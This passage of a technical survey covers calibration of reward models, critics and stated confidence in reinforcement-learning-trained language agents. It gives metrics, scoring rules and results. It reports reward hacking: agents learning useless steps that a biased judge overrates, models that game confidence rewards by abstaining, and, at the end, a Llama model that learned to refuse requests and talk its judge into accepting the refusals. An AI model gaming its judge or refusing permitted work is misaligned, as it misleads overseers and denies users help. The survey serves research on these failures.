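| TRIAGE, 8B reasoning judge | 87.5% | 77.2% |

In a test on 135 hand-labelled steps, regressions in successful attempts were the hardest to find. The judge's F1 score on these was 29.2 without reasoning and 86.1 with it, where 100 would mean that it found all of them and raised no false alarms. A 32-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored only 35.9, so reasoning helped much more than size. Only 35 of the steps were of this kind, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

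The 8B judge was about the same size as the agent, so an agent of this size might be able to score its own steps. MISE prompts the model to give marks without explaining them. Letting it reason first is an obvious thing to try, and might correct the bias toward inventory checks more directly than a reward based on the total.

Failed attempts need a different method, because MISE's calibration reward discourages the agent from giving their steps any credit. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts at reasoning problems when every attempt in a GRPO group is wrong. A judge finds the first error in each attempt, and the reward rises with the share of steps before it. An attempt whose first three of five steps are sound then earns a higher reward than one that went wrong at the start, so the model can learn from the group. The judge finds the error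 by comparing the attempt with a reference solution, so this method needs expert labels. It also suits proofs and calculations better than agent tasks, because agents can often recover from a wrong turn.

### Paying the agent to predict its own success

Like MISE, *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to judge itself. The agent reviews each attempt, rates its progress from 0 to 1, predicts whether it succeeded and writes down a lesson for later attempts. An attempt earns a bonus only if its rating exceeds the best average success rate so far on that task. If the agent's best group of attempts succeeded 25% of the time and it rates a new attempt at 0.6, the bonus is 0.35. Every step in the attempt receives the same bonus, so the rating helps to tell one failure from another but doesn't show which steps were good.

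In WebShop, GRPO with discounted rewards succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, and adding the bonus raised this to 79.7%. The full method reached 78.9% with an untrained reviewer that was told the outcome of each attempt. It reached 82.3% with a reviewer that had to predict the outcome and was rewarded for correct predictions. The untrained reviewer also became less accurate as the agent improved, much as the uncalibrated agent's marks did in the cooking game.

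Zhang and colleagues multiply the reward for correct predictions by the attempt's own reward. If a failed attempt earns zero, correctly predicting a failure also earns nothing, so an agent that always predicted success would earn as much from its predictions as one that predicted every outcome correctly. The agent that always predicted success would also look more accurate as its success rate rose.

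Training one model both to act and to judge its actions can also hurt its performance. With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reviewer raised success in WebShop from 71.9% to 80.5% but lowered it in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 39.1% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning to judge interfered with learning to act.

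## How are scores and stated confidence matched to real success rates?

MISE rewards an agent when its marks add up to about the right total. Calibration in the statistical sense is stricter, because scores must match success rates at every value $q$, not just in total:

$$P(\text{success}\mid \text{score}=q)=q$$

This is a property of many attempts together, and no single attempt can confirm or refute it. (STeCa's repair of trajectories shares only the name.)

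### Three measures on ten attempts

Suppose a judge scores ten cooking attempts while they are still under way. It gives five of them 0.9, and three of these succeed. It gives the other five 0.3, and one succeeds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts attempts with similar scores into groups and averages the gap between score and success rate, weighted by group size. Here it is $0.5\times|0.9-0.6|+0.5\times|0.3-0.2|=0.20$. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the result, which is 1 or 0:

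$$\frac{3(0.1)^2+2(0.9)^2+1(0.7)^2+4(0.3)^2}{10}=0.25$$

Lower is better for both. The table compares this judge with two others. The last column, AUROC, measures only the ranking, with ties counting half.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every attempt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Correcting the scores to 0.6 and 0.2 removes the calibration error and keeps the ranking. Giving every attempt 0.4 also removes the error, but the scores then no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that a judge can get a good ECE this way. The Brier score penalises such uniform scoring, though it seldom reaches zero even for a calibrated judge, because the results are uncertain. The agent succeeds 40% of the time in all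 three rows, so the differences between them come from the judge's scores.

### Why the Brier score favours honest probabilities

If an attempt has a real chance $p$ of success and the judge gives it $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is smallest at $q=p$. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Many natural-looking scoring rules are not proper. *SEVA* (2026) trains a model to check whether sources support a claim. It adds 0.15 times the model's stated confidence to the reward when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong. If the model states confidence $q$ and is right with probability $p$, the expected value of this term is $q(0.25p-0.10)$, which rises with $q$ whenever $p$ is above 0.4. A model with a 45% chance of being right therefore does best by claiming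 certainty, although the paper describes the term as a penalty for overconfidence.

### Process reward models are often too optimistic

Park and colleagues compared PRM scores with Monte Carlo estimates of success for partial solutions to maths problems. Two well-known PRMs tended to overestimate the chance of success, especially for weaker models and for hard, unfamiliar problems. Some scores were close to 1 when almost no continuation succeeded.

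Part of the problem is that the real chance depends on which model will finish the solution, and a PRM doesn't have that information.

Park and colleagues correct a process reward model by retraining its last layer on measured success rates. The retrained layer gives several estimates, such as low, middle and high ones. For the 10% estimate, the loss for guessing too high is nine times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount, so the layer learns a figure that the real rate should exceed about 90% of the time. They also tried temperature scaling, a standard method that stretches or shrinks all scores by one common setting, and found it inadequate. That would be expected if the size of the error depends on the problem and the model.

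The low estimate is useful for deciding how many attempts to make. An agent needs five attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success if each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, and 29 if each has a 10% chance. If the PRM gives 0.5 when the real rate is 0.1, five attempts will produce at least one success only 41% of the time.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replace this correction with one that prevents the low estimate from exceeding the high one. For PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably, it was better calibrated than Park and colleagues' type of correction. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds a version of the Brier score that counts only overestimates, which suits search because overrated steps do the most harm there. All three papers test reasoning within a single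 answer. Making the same measurements for agents would require restarting the environment.

### When does a miscalibrated reward change training?

Park and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several attempts doesn't require calibrated scores, because only their order matters. GRPO requires little calibration, since adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The four cooking attempts in the table have different real chances of success, and only the second includes an idle inventory check.

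| Real chance | Advantage from the real chances | Every score 0.2 too high | Only the second score too high, by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.41 | +1.41 | +0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | +1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.43 |

An agent still learns the right behavior from a judge that overrates everything equally, but if the judge overrates inventory checks, the agent learns to check its inventory. Here the second judge has the lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.075 compared with 0.20 if each attempt is its own group. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on.

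A uniform error can still do harm when the trainer sums the rewards for each step, because the error adds up over longer attempts. An extra 0.1 per step raises the total by 0.5 for a five-step attempt and by 2.0 for a twenty-step attempt.

### SCRIBE: a lookup table from verdicts to success rates

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, correct errors that differ between kinds of action. Their method trains agents that use tools, and it scores subgoals, each of which can cover several steps:

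1. A small model splits each attempt into subgoals and matches each one to a type. There are roughly 400 to 500 types for maths and a similar number for tool use, each with its own grading checklist.
2. GPT-5-mini scores the subgoal from 0 to 3 using that checklist.
3. A lookup table adjusts the score according to how often attempts with that score on that type of subgoal went on to complete the task.
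4. The trainer averages the adjusted scores, gives the average a weight of 0.3 and the final result a weight of 0.7, and trains the agent with GRPO.

If attempts scoring 2 on "find the recipe" succeed 68% of the time and attempts scoring 3 succeed 70% of the time, the table raises the 2 to almost the value of a 3. If a 3 on another type of subgoal leads to success only 35% of the time, the table lowers it. This makes scores comparable across subgoals, which matters when GRPO compares attempts that took different routes.

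The table never changes the order of scores within a type, so it can't correct the judge for scoring the worse of two ways to find a recipe above the better one. It also measures how often success followed a subgoal, not whether the subgoal contributed. If the agent checks its inventory mostly in attempts that are going well, the check will keep a high score even if it doesn't help.

With SCRIBE, Qwen3-4B's overall score on BFCL rose from 33.0 to 51.3. A PRM that used the same judge on single steps, without the types, reached 44.6. This comparison changes the checklists, the subgoals and the table at once, so the table's own contribution is unknown. Lowering the weight on the subgoal scores from 0.3 to 0.1 cut SCRIBE's score to 33.3, barely above the untrained model, and raising it to 0.5 cut the score to 36.1.

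Jiang and Ferraro also had the judge rescore a fixed set of subgoals during training, and nearly all the scores stayed the same. This suggests the judge is consistent, but the success rate of subgoals with a given score can still change as the agent improves. The method regroups the subgoal types every 1,000 training steps, and the new types would need new outcome counts.

### Kimi K2: keeping the critic up to date

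To keep its critic's scores in line with real results, Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, updates the critic throughout training. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model acts as its own critic, using written rubrics to compare pairs of its answers to open-ended requests, and these comparisons supply the reward. The model also attempts tasks with checkable results, such as maths and code, and its latest attempts and their results continuously update the critic.

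The report describes this as recalibrating the critic along with the policy. But the critic ranks answers and doesn't output a probability of success, so this is calibration only in a loose sense. The method also assumes that a critic that gets better at recognising working code gets better at judging essays. It still relies on human work, since the critic was initially trained on preference datasets and some of the rubrics came from human annotators.

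In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), generative reward models judge coding and search agents as well as chat, on top of the verified rewards. The main protection against reward hacking is a choice of several alternative rubrics. If one rubric has a blind spot, another may cover it, but agreement among rubrics can't show how often the judged attempts really succeed. Both models' training objectives subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A uniform shift still cancels, but a judge that exaggerates every difference makes the updates larger. (Kimi has since introduced a larger model, K3.)

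### A pass/fail reward teaches an agent to guess

The agent's stated confidence is separate from the reward score. A pass/fail reward gives the agent no reason to express doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that scores a right answer 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

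Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability instead. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one,

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The average score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance $p$ of being right. That score is $p^2$, so it rises with $p$. A model with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average if it states 80% and 0.60 if it states 100%. If it deliberately answers wrong and states 0%, it scores 0, so it can't gain by failing predictably.

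The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them, and also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail reward, with a second model to state confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
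| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The error of 0.37 is exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get if it always stated 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated this error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, though, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The second model, which learned to predict whether the first was right, came close to RLCR on ECE, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and required running two large models.

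RLCR's reward reduced error more than its reasoning about uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, asking the pass/fail model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without that analysis had an error of 0.09. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also having the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

A scoring rule can also train the probabilities a model assigns to a list of options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward equal to the result, 1 or 0, minus the probability of the option the model picked. An option with probability 0.7 earns 0.3 when right and −0.7 when wrong, which averages to zero if it is right 70% of the time. The update follows the Brier score's gradient and needs only the chosen option's result, which is usually all an agent observes.

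### How a confidence reward can go wrong

The relative weight of the two parts of the reward can affect whether the model attempts hard questions. If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model then gets a higher expected reward by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

Tan and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B. On the hardest questions in modified HotpotQA, accuracy was 21.0% with a pass/fail reward and 9.6% with the doubled Brier score. On the easiest questions, it was 62.7% with the pass/fail reward and 53.0% with the doubled Brier score. Accuracy dropped to almost zero on one maths dataset but barely changed on another. Training on the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, produced a perfectly calibrated model that had stopped answering, with accuracy below 0.1% on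 every dataset.

### Search makes agents more overconfident, and code less

These experiments involved single answers, but in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call tools over several turns. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one given only instructions for using tools, and one trained with reinforcement learning to use them. The table gives average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

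| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having searched as a reason for confidence. This explanation is plausible, but the search agents answered factual questions and the code agents solved maths problems, so the type of question could explain some of the difference. The code agents were also still almost 90% confident in their wrong answers.

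### Keeping right answers ahead of wrong ones

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state better confidence. They were concerned that under RLCR a right answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Their margin-separated reward keeps the two apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if right}\\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

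A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with SimpleQA-verified as the unfamiliar test:

| Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| RLCR with a third of the Brier score | 44.5% | 0.307 | 35.8% | 0.203 |
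| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |

The agent trained with RLCR was by far the best calibrated but also the least useful. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but an honest effort still has the highest expected reward under RLCR. More likely, the agent got stuck stating 0% confidence every time, which earns a reward of 0 whether its answer is right or wrong and so gives it no incentive to find the right one. When Tan and colleagues used the same reward and base model on single answers, however, accuracy fell by about two points at most.

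When $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$, the margin-separated reward equals $(1+\beta)c-\beta(q-c)^2$, which is a constant multiple of RLCR with a smaller weight on the Brier score. With $\beta=0.5$, it matches the third row of the table apart from that constant. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ, the reward is no longer proper. For example, when $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%.

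The improvement carried over to real web search and to code. Calibration error on MATH-500 fell from 0.151 to 0.057, but on AIME 2025, where the agent rarely succeeds, it fell only from 0.687 to 0.519. In all these tests the agent states its confidence once, about its final answer. These rewards don't train it to give a reliable estimate before it acts, which an agent would need before sending an email or deleting a file.

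### Calibration needs fresh, verified outcomes

All of these methods rely on some ground truth. RLCR and the margin-separated reward need a correct answer to every training question. SCRIBE's table needs the final results of many attempts for each type of subgoal, and correcting a PRM requires repeated continuations with known answers. Kimi K2's critic can judge tasks without checkable results, but this depends on having other tasks with checkable results.

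Checking calibration takes less data than training does. If 80 of 100 verified attempts with a score of 0.8 succeed, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so about a thousand attempts would give a reasonable check of ten score levels. Further training can make the check out of date. If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 70%, a score of 0.4 that was right at the start is 30 points too low. RLCR mostly avoids this during training because it scores the current model's confidence against its current answers, but a lookup table or a corrected PRM has to be refitted as the agent changes.

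### What can calibration mean when nobody can check success?

A research report or a long plan may have no agreed definition of success to check a probability against. One option is to test whether an agent's probabilities are consistent with each other. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer. If only one can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. For the model trained with RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which shows overconfidence without needing an answer key. However, a model that gives 90% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one would still pass this test.

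Another option is to break the work into parts that someone can check. Tan and colleagues describe a method that attaches a confidence to each sentence of a long answer and scores that confidence by whether the sentence is judged factually correct. A report can still fail to answer the question even if every sentence in it is true.

A developer can also define success as a judge's approval. A stated confidence of 80% then means that the judge would pass eight of ten such reports, which anyone can test by running the judge. But a judge can approve bad work, so confidence that matches its approval rate may not match the real success rate. The Llama model that learned to refuse requests and persuade its judge to accept the refusals could have stated a 95% chance of approval and been perfectly calibrated while still refusing the requests.
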